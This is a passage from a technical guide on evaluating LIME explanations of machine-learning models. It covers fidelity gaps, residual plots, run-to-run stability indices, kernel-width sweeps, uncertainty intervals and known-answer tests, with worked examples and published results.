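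In *Visual Diagnostics of a Model Explainer*, Goode and Hofmann use the gap to compare LIME's settings. For each setting, they explain many predictions and average the squared gaps. Their example is a random forest that predicts whether two bullets came from the same gun. The average can help to choose a setting, but it doesn't show which individual explanations are good.

A small gap also doesn't guarantee a correct slope. In the savings example, the gap was exactly zero, but the coefficient had the wrong sign. In binned mode, even a linear model usually has a gap.

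White and d'Avila Garcez propose a stricter test for classifiers. They change one feature in small steps until the model's class flips, then calculate where the surrogate predicts the flip. In an example from their method, CLEAR, a patient had a 0.72 probability of diabetes. Her standardised glucose had to fall from 0.24 to −1.08 to change the classification, while the regression predicted that −0.72 would be enough.

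They warn that goodness-of-fit measures can be "highly misleading" about how accurate such predictions are. A surrogate can fit most points well and still be wrong about where the class changes. The test also works for unbinned LIME, but not for binned LIME, because a binned surrogate gives the same prediction for every value within the instance's bin. The test changes one feature at a time, so it can miss errors that appear only when two features change together.

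### Plotting the residuals

A residual is the model's output minus the surrogate's prediction for one perturbed point. Plotting the residuals against each feature can show why the fit is poor. Drawing points with larger weights as larger dots makes the plot easier to read.

If the surrogate is adequate, the residuals show no pattern. A U shape means the model curves, and a sudden jump means it has a step. For the applicant who earns 100, the residuals stay close to zero up to an income of 90 and then fall steadily, by about half a point per thousand. This fall reflects the model's cap on income, which was not visible in the score of 0.99.

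In binned mode, the residuals rise or fall inside each bin even for a linear model, because the surrogate gives the same value to every income in the bin. The user should look for changes in that pattern from one bin to the next.

Plotting residuals against one feature at a time can miss interactions. For the earlier model that outputs 1 when two features have the same sign, the residuals form two flat bands when plotted against either feature. Plotting the two features against each other and colouring the points by residual shows a checkerboard pattern.

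With ten features, there are 45 pairs to plot, so the user can first calculate the correlation between the residuals and the product of the two features in each pair, then plot only the pairs with the strongest correlations. For two standard normal features with equally weighted points, the sign model's correlation is 2/π ≈ 0.64. This shortcut can miss interactions that don't resemble a product, and neither it nor the plots will reliably find interactions among three features.

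Residual plots show only the points LIME sampled. Colouring these points by whether they break a rule, or by how confidently the classifier marks them as artificial, shows whether the fit is good on the realistic ones.

### Fidelity on real neighbours

The most direct way to check whether a surrogate describes real cases is to test it on the real records closest to the instance, preferably ones that were not in the training data. The user runs the model on these records, converts them to the surrogate's inputs, and compares the surrogate's predictions with the model's. This tests the sampling, the kernel and the linear fit together.

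In the income example, the model gives 70 points to every applicant who earns between 90 and 110 and is otherwise average. The surrogate's predictions rise from about 69 to 79 over the same range. It would be more accurate to assume that everyone nearby gets the same score as the applicant, and this assumption is a useful baseline for any local explanation. R² is less useful here because it can be very low or undefined when the neighbours' scores hardly differ.

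The result depends on how far the neighbourhood extends. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) therefore defines local fidelity for a stated radius around the instance and measures it at increasing radii. On an artificial dataset of two crescent-shaped classes, globally important features influenced LIME's surrogate and lowered its fidelity near the instance. Reporting the error at several radii would show users where the explanation stops being accurate.

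In tables with many columns, there may be too few close neighbours for a precise result. Some software, like DLIME, fits the surrogate to real records. The R package iml uses the original data instead of normal draws. *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (2021) describes a version for recommender systems that also perturbs with real data only. Fidelity measured on the records used for the fit would be too optimistic, so the check needs records that the fit did not use.

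The auditor also can't use real neighbours to find out whether the model uses savings or only income. If the model adds 10 points per standard deviation of income and ignores savings, and the two features have a correlation of 0.95, a surrogate that wrongly adds 5 points per standard deviation of each would still have an R² of 0.975 on real applicants.

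## Repeated runs, changed settings and known answers

LIME draws new random points each time it runs, so explaining the same prediction twice can produce two different lists of features. Repeating the run shows how much of a list is due to chance, and changing settings such as the kernel width shows how much is due to those choices. To check whether the coefficients are right, the user needs a model whose correct explanation they already know.

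### Measuring agreement between runs

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) defines two indices, each ranging from 0 to 100, for repeated runs on the same instance with the same settings.

The variables stability index (VSI) compares which features the runs select:

1. Run LIME m times, keeping p features each time.
2. For every pair of runs, count the features that appear in both and divide by p.
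3. Average these shares over all the pairs and multiply by 100.

Suppose three runs keep three features each. The first two select income, debt and savings, and the third selects income, debt and age. The three pairs of runs share 3/3, 2/3 and 2/3 of their features, an average of about 78%, so the VSI is 78.

A VSI should be compared with the value expected from random selection. If LIME picked p features at random from a table with P columns, the index would average 100 × p/P, or 35 for seven features out of 20. The index is always 100 when the explanation lists every column, as it does by default in a ten-column table.

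The coefficients stability index (CSI) compares the sizes of the coefficients:

1. For each run that selected a given feature, compute a 95% confidence interval, which is the coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.
2. For each pair of these runs, check whether the two intervals overlap.
3. Take the share of overlapping pairs as the feature's score.
4. Average the scores over the features and multiply by 100.

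The standard errors come from regression theory. When the features are independent and the ridge penalty is negligible, the formula is approximately

standard error ≈ √(σ̂² / S), where σ̂² = Σᵢ πᵢeᵢ² / (n − p)

Here eᵢ is the surrogate's error at point i, and S is again the total weight times the variance of the neighbourhood.

The CSI is a lenient test because two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only if the coefficients differ by more than 3.9 standard errors. If the standard errors are right, this happens in about 0.6% of pairs. The intervals widen as the coefficients get noisier, so if the formula predicted the variation between runs correctly, the CSI would be about 99 however much the coefficients varied.

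A low CSI therefore means that the coefficients vary more than the formula predicts, which is likely with a narrow kernel. The formula counts every perturbed point as a full observation, but with ten features and a kernel width of 0.5, 5,000 points count for only about 30 full observations. If the surrogate's errors are about as large far from the instance as near it, the intervals for an average instance are nearly ten times too narrow. The standard deviation of each coefficient across the runs is easier to interpret than the CSI, because it is in the model's units and doesn't depend on the formula.

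Visani and colleagues tried the indices on a gradient boosting model trained on Italian loan applications. They ran LIME ten times on one good payer, keeping seven of 20 features each time. One choice of settings gave high values on both indices. With a badly chosen kernel width and ridge penalty, the feature lists differed from run to run. Computing the indices took 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. They warn that high values only show that the runs agree, and that the explanation may still describe the model poorly.

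### How many points are enough

More perturbed points make the runs agree better, but a user can't easily tell in advance how many she needs. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, estimate the number while LIME is choosing its features. (This is not Gaudel and colleagues' s-LIME.)

S-LIME builds the list one feature at a time. At each step it looks for the feature most correlated with the surrogate's current residuals. Let ĉ₁ be the average product of the leading feature and the residuals, and ĉ₂ the same for the runner-up, with signs flipped if necessary to make both positive. S-LIME accepts the leader if

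ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z √(2s² / n)

where s² is the variance, over the perturbed points, of the difference between the two products. Z is 1.645 for a 5% error rate. The factor of 2 is there because the test predicts the result of a rerun, and both the current run and the rerun have random error.

If the test fails, S-LIME calculates how many points would have been enough and starts again with that many:

n′ = n × (Z / z)², where z = (ĉ₁ − ĉ₂) / √(2s² / n)

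For example, suppose the leader is ahead by 0.02 with 1,000 points, and s is 0.5. Then z is 0.89, which is too small, and n′ is about 3,400. A lead half as large would need about 13,500 points. If two features matter equally, no number of points is enough, so the user sets a maximum, and the explanation should report the two features as tied.

Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on the same instance. They tested a random forest for breast cancer data with 30 features and a neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points, which LIME treats as 600 columns. The table shows the average Jaccard index between the runs' top features. For the network, it includes one of the two patients they tested.

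| Features compared | Forest, LIME | Forest, S-LIME | Network, LIME | Network, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

For the forest, LIME always found the same top two features but often swapped their order. Much of S-LIME's advantage must come from its larger samples, because LIME had 1,000 points, a fifth of the package's default for tables, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network. S-LIME contributes a way to work out when the extra points are necessary. It stabilises the order of the features but doesn't directly control the precision of their coefficients.

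### Why agreement is not correctness

As the number of sampled points grows, LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values. Tan and colleagues proved this for binary features. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) proved it for images and notes that essentially the same result holds for tables. The limit depends on the model, the instance and LIME's settings, and these theorems don't guarantee that it equals the model's slope at the instance.

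In the earlier ten-column example with f(x) = x₁², unbinned LIME returned about 0.9 at x₁ = 3, where the true slope is 6. If the instance is average on the other features, increasing the sample from 5,000 to 500,000 points reduces the standard deviation between runs from about 0.05 to 0.005, but the results still center on about 0.9.

Nanduri and colleagues, in their July 2026 study of energy systems, nevertheless treat stability as evidence of a good fit. They propose to run LIME K = 10 times and compute

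stability = 1 − (1/K) Σₖ ‖wₖ − w̄‖ / ‖w̄‖

where wₖ is the list of coefficients from run k, w̄ is the average list, and ‖·‖ is the length of a list treated as a vector. They say that a value close to 1 shows that the surrogate has found a local linear approximation that works well.

This doesn't follow, because the formula doesn't measure how closely the surrogate matches the model. For the x₁² example, stability would be about 0.93 with 5,000 points and 0.99 with 500,000, but the slope would be equally wrong in both cases. A program that always returned "income: +1", regardless of the model, would score exactly 1.

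An explanation can be wrong even when both its stability and its surrogate score are high. The earlier explanation for the applicant who earns 100, above the lender's cap of 90, had the wrong income slope but a surrogate score of 0.99, and its stability would also be about 0.99.

Low stability doesn't necessarily mean that LIME's explanation is wrong, either. If the model's output is nearly constant around the instance, the average coefficients are close to zero. The stability calculation divides by the length of this average coefficient vector, so the result is low or even negative, although the coefficients correctly show that no feature matters much.

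Nanduri and colleagues say that LIME was very consistent for their fault detector and more variable for energy use near the boundaries between building types. However, their stability scores for these neural networks, 0.998 and 0.719, measure how much SHAP's explanation changes when the input changes slightly, so they aren't evidence about repeated runs of LIME.

An experiment in the S-LIME paper had a known answer but didn't use it. Zhou and colleagues explained the function

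f(x) = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.05)² + 5.2x₄ + 5x₅

at the point (0.51, 0.49, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). They report that S-LIME selected the same features in the same order in every run, but not whether the order was right. They expected x₁ to come before x₂. Differentiating the formula gives slopes of 10.9 for x₁ and 11.3 for x₂, so at this point x₂ should come first. The stability score would be perfect with either order.

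In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured agreement and correctness separately when explaining a classifier of scanned documents. They compared several ways of dividing a page into regions, measuring how similarly repeated runs ranked the regions (1 is perfect agreement) and how well the surrogate fitted. They also started from a blank page and restored the regions in LIME's order of importance. A good order makes the classifier confident early, which gives a high insertion score.

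| Regions | Agreement between runs | Surrogate R² | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 |
| Text boxes, and the rest of the page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 |
| Patches of similar pixels (SLIC) | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 |
| Patches of similar pixels (Quickshift) | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 |

A different choice of regions scored best on each measure. The regions with the best surrogate fit had the second-worst insertion score. The insertion score is also flawed, because half-blank pages are also unrealistic, but the table shows that one measure can't replace another. However, very low agreement coincided with poor explanations in this study.

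### Changing the kernel width, the bins and the centre

In a sweep, the user explains the same instance several times, changing one setting at a time. The user first measures the standard deviation between runs with the settings unchanged, because any change smaller than that could be due to chance. The user then tries kernel widths from perhaps a quarter of the default to twice the default, compares quartile bins with deciles and with unbinned mode, and turns `sample_around_instance` on and off.

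The next table shows a sweep for the applicant who earns 100, using ten columns and unbinned mode. The coefficient is 10 times the share of the weight on incomes below 90. These values hold when there are enough points to make the effects of chance and the ridge penalty negligible.

| Kernel width | Income coefficient, default centre | Surrogate score, default centre | Income coefficient, centred on the applicant |
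|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | +9.6 | 0.99 | +2.9 |
| 1 | +8.6 | 0.95 | +2.4 |
| 0.5 | +5.0 | 0.73 | +1.3 |
| 0.25 | +0.7 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

The sweep shows a problem that was not visible in the reruns or the default surrogate score. If the model were linear in income, every coefficient in the sweep would be the same. Instead, they fall from 9.6 to almost zero, so income must have a weaker effect near this applicant than nearer the average, and no single coefficient can describe both effects.

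A sweep with only 5,000 points could give the right answer for the wrong reason. At a width of 0.5 with the default centre, the ridge penalty would pull this applicant's coefficient close to zero. The true slope is zero, but the penalty would also pull the coefficient close to zero if the model were steep there.

In binned mode, a linear model's coefficients change with the bins, so some variation is normal. Trying other bins still reveals features whose coefficients vanish only because of where the bin edges lie. If a coefficient is near zero with quartiles but clearly positive or negative with deciles and in unbinned mode, the quartiles are probably hiding the feature's effect.

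Agreement across a sweep of settings is stronger evidence than agreement between reruns, because it suggests that the model is close to linear over all the regions the user tried. But LIME draws the features independently at every setting, so all of the explanations may rely on combinations of values that real applicants never have.

### OptiLIME's trade between fit and stability

A user may want to choose one width automatically instead of inspecting a whole table. *OptiLIME* (Visani, Bagli and Chesani, 2020) starts from the observation that a wider kernel gives weight to more points, so the coefficients vary less between runs, but a straight line usually fits the wider region less well. In the paper's test on a one-feature curve, the CSI rose and the surrogate's R² fell as the kernel widened.

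OptiLIME asks the user for a target R², such as 0.9, and looks for the widest kernel that reaches it. To do this it maximises a score that peaks at the target:

- If R² is at or below the target, the score is R².
- If R² is above the target, the score is 2 × target − R².

With a target R² of 0.9, OptiLIME gives a width a score of 0.9 if its R² is exactly 0.9, and 0.85 if its R² is either 0.85 or 0.95. Because R² is slightly random, OptiLIME searches for the width with Bayesian optimisation, which is designed for noisy functions. In the paper's example, it tried 20 random widths and then 40 more that the search selected.

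Visani, Bagli and Chesani applied the method to a 79-feature model of death risk, trained on data from a large US health survey. One extra year of age raised the predicted risk by 3.56 points for a person aged 65 and by 0.79 for a person aged 49. The difference is medically plausible, but there was no known answer to check it against.

OptiLIME depends on R² falling as the kernel widens. Taylor's theorem supports this for a smooth model in a small enough region, but in the sweep for the high earner, R² rises from 0.2 to 0.99 as the kernel widens. Fit and stability are both best at the widths where the estimated local slope is most wrong. With a target R² of 0.9, OptiLIME would choose a width of about 0.77 and report a slope of roughly +7.6 for an applicant whose true slope is zero.

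The paper also argues that LIME should drop the ridge penalty. Ridge regression helps when noisy data leave several sets of coefficients almost equally plausible, but LIME's data contain no noise, so the penalty can only distort the fit. This is good advice for narrow kernels in unbinned mode, although removing the penalty doesn't make up for a lack of nearby points. The CSI, which OptiLIME uses to measure stability, relies on standard errors that assume Gaussian noise, even though LIME's data have none.

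### What an uncertainty interval covers

Some variants of LIME report an interval for each coefficient. BayesLIME, which Slack and colleagues introduced in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020), gives 95% credible intervals, ranges that have a 95% probability of containing the feature's importance under a statistical model. It also uses this uncertainty to estimate how many points to sample.

Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, set out the statistical model, which their own method, EAGLE, shares:

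f(zᵢ) = φ₁zᵢ₁ + … + φ_d zᵢ_d + εᵢ, where εᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²/πᵢ

The φ's are the importances and εᵢ is an error that tends to be larger at points with less weight. BayesLIME starts with a prior under which the importances are probably near zero. With the standard prior, its best estimates match those of a ridge regression with λ = 1, apart from the treatment of the intercept. So for the same points, BayesLIME gives essentially the same coefficients as LIME, with intervals around them.

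The error term εᵢ is the weak part of this model. When f is deterministic, the errors come entirely from misfit, not noise. They follow a pattern that does not average out as more points are drawn.

The intervals have some meaning because the points are random, so the misfit at each point varies by chance. With many points, a coefficient's distribution across reruns is close to normal even if the errors are not. But the Gaussian formula can get the width of that distribution wrong. In the x₁² example, it gives an interval of about 0.9 ± 0.04, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.018. The actual standard deviation is larger, at 0.047, because the surrogate's errors are largest at extreme values of x₁, which also have the most influence on the slope. Across reruns, these intervals would contain LIME's limiting value only a little over half the time and would practically never contain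 the true slope of 6.

So the interval covers, at best, the randomness of sampling at one choice of settings. It doesn't cover the choice of kernel width, bins or centre, the difference between an average slope and the slope at the instance, or the effect of unrealistic points. It also leaves out uncertainty in the model's prediction. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) points out that LIME works on point predictions, so an explanation that looks confident can encourage users to rely on a doubtful prediction.

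EAGLE uses the same kind of surrogate but chooses its points more deliberately. It starts with ten random points, then repeatedly generates 1,000 candidates and sends the ten with the highest value of this expression to the model:

π(z) × zᵀVz

The weight π(z) favours candidates near the instance. V is the covariance of the coefficients without the factor σ², so zᵀVz is large for candidates that would help estimate poorly determined coefficients. V depends on the positions and weights of the earlier points, but not on the model's outputs. Given the same random candidates, EAGLE would therefore select the same points for a straight line and for a step function. It can't detect where the model is nonlinear and sample more densely there.

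Chugh and colleagues prove that the number of queries needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of features. The proof assumes that the model's outputs are a linear function plus Gaussian noise. The guarantee isn't needed for a deterministic linear model, because solving for the coefficients takes only one more point than there are features. A nonlinear model doesn't have the "true" importances that the guarantee refers to.

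The tests covered 50 random forest predictions on each of four tabular datasets, with 500 queries per explanation. The table shows the Jaccard index between the top five features of repeated runs. Tilia is a variant of LIME that fits a shallow decision tree.

| Dataset | LIME | BayesLIME | Tilia | EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| German credit | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
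| Adult income | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Gamma telescope | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.79 |

EAGLE was the most repeatable on three of the four datasets. BayesLIME's intervals did not make its explanations more repeatable than plain LIME's. On COMPAS, EAGLE took about 8 seconds per explanation and LIME took 0.11. In 8 seconds LIME could have used roughly 40,000 points, so EAGLE's advantage matters mainly when each query to the model is slow or expensive. These results don't measure whether any of the methods found the right features.

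### Models with known answers

In a known-answer test, the user runs LIME on a model whose correct explanation she can work out without LIME. She writes a formula, or trains a simple model on her own data, and uses the same LIME settings she plans to use on the real model. The formula should have a shape she is worried about, such as a cap, a step or an interaction.

She has to decide beforehand what counts as correct. For an additive model, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …, the correct answer could be the slope of f₁ at the instance or the contribution, f₁(x₁) minus its average over the data. These can differ. For the lender's high earner, the slope for income is zero, but income contributes 20 points more than it would at the average income of 50. LIME's coefficients are comparable to slopes without binning and closer to contributions with it.

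Subtracting the average matters because an additive model's parts aren't unique. Adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ leaves every prediction unchanged, but would alter a ranking based on the raw values.

Two smaller tests work on the real model. Both need a wrapper around the prediction function:

- **An unused column.** The wrapper adds a column of random numbers to the table and removes it before calling the model. LIME's coefficient for this column should be zero, so its size in a few runs shows how large a coefficient can get by chance.
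- **A planted slope.** The wrapper adds 10 points per standard deviation of income to the model's output. Because the explanation of a sum is the sum of the explanations, the unbinned income coefficient should rise by 10 when the user reruns LIME with the same random points and keeps all the features. With ten features and a width of 0.5, it would rise by only about 2.4 for an average instance, which exposes the effect of the ridge penalty.

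Passing these tests shows that LIME can recover a simple effect with the chosen settings, but a straight line may still be a poor fit for the rest of the model.

In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Neural Ranking Models*, Akhavan Rahnama, Galera Alfaro and colleagues ran a larger known-answer test on an additive search-ranking model. A separate small neural network scores each of 100 features, and the sum of these scores determines a document's rank, so each feature's score can serve as the known answer.

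They compared four ways of generating points:

- Gaussian sampling adds normal noise to the document being explained.
- SMOTE (synthetic minority over-sampling technique) mixes the feature values of the document's near neighbours.
- Latin hypercube sampling spreads the points evenly over each feature's range.
- Their deterministic LIME (DLIME) clusters Latin hypercube points and keeps the cluster nearest to the document. The original DLIME uses real rows instead.

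They explained the documents that the model ranked second and tenth for 20 search queries. Their overlap measure is the share of top K features that the explanation and the known answer have in common, summed over different values of K. The second measure, rank-biased overlap (RBO), gives more weight to the top of the list. The table shows the results with 5,000 points.

| Method | Overlap, rank 2 | Overlap, rank 10 | RBO, rank 2 | RBO, rank 10 |
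|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 2.44 | 2.31 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| SMOTE | 2.12 | 2.13 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Latin hypercube | 2.46 | 2.31 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Deterministic (DLIME) | 2.42 | 2.29 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Official LIME | 1.94 | 1.97 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| SHAP | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Random scores | 1.93 | 1.93 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Official LIME did barely better than random scores, and using more points didn't help. For documents ranked second, its overlap was 1.92 with 500 points and 1.94 with 5,000. The four new variants did better on overlap but were mostly indistinguishable from random on RBO.

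The "Gaussian" row does not test LIME's default sampling, because the noise is centred on the document. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of sampling, because all four variants drop the binning and the feature selection, and fit the surrogate to a yes-or-no label for whether a perturbed document would outrank a chosen one. Latin hypercube points are not normally distributed, yet they did as well as Gaussian ones. This suggests that the other changes account for much of the gap between these variants and official LIME. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues think the binning is an important part of it.

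SHAP scored about the same as random, which raises doubts about the test itself. For an additive model, SHAP's exact values are each feature's score minus that score's average, so SHAP should come close to the known answer if that answer is correctly centred. The paper doesn't mention subtracting the averages, and if the known answers are uncentred scores, the ranking partly reflects arbitrary constants. Before using a known-answer test to judge LIME, it helps to check that a method that should pass does.

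### An order for the checks

The steps below start with the checks that, if they fail, could make later results impossible to interpret. For example, comparing kernel widths is pointless while the coefficients still change from run to run. The third, fourth and sixth steps are the previous section's checks on a single explanation.

| Step | Check | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
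| 1 | Add an unused column and, in unbinned mode, a planted slope | The settings can recover a simple effect | Chance or the ridge penalty distorts the coefficients. Use more points, a smaller penalty or a wider kernel |
| 2 | Run LIME ten times and compare the features and coefficients | Chance has little effect. The coefficients may still be wrong | Increase the number of points by S-LIME's rule. If two features keep swapping places, report a tie |
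| 3 | Look at the surrogate score, the typical error, the gap at the instance and the residuals | The surrogate fits most of the points LIME sampled | Rule out a nearly constant output and the loss of detail from binning. Otherwise the model is curved, stepped or interactive, and the residuals may show which |
| 4 | Measure the weight on impossible or remote points, and refit without them | The coefficients don't depend on unrealistic cases | The explanation may describe the formula, but it shouldn't guide advice to a real person |
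| 5 | Change the kernel width, the bins and the sampling centre | The model is probably close to linear over the regions tried | No single coefficient is enough. Report the coefficient with its width, or describe how it changes |
| 6 | Compare the surrogate with the model on real records near the instance | The surrogate's predictions hold for real cases like this one | Don't use the explanation for predictions about such cases, even if steps 1 to 3 went well |
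| 7 | Run the same settings on formulas with a cap, a step or an interaction | The settings can cope with those shapes | A similar effect in the real model could go unnoticed. Use a different surrogate or query the model directly |
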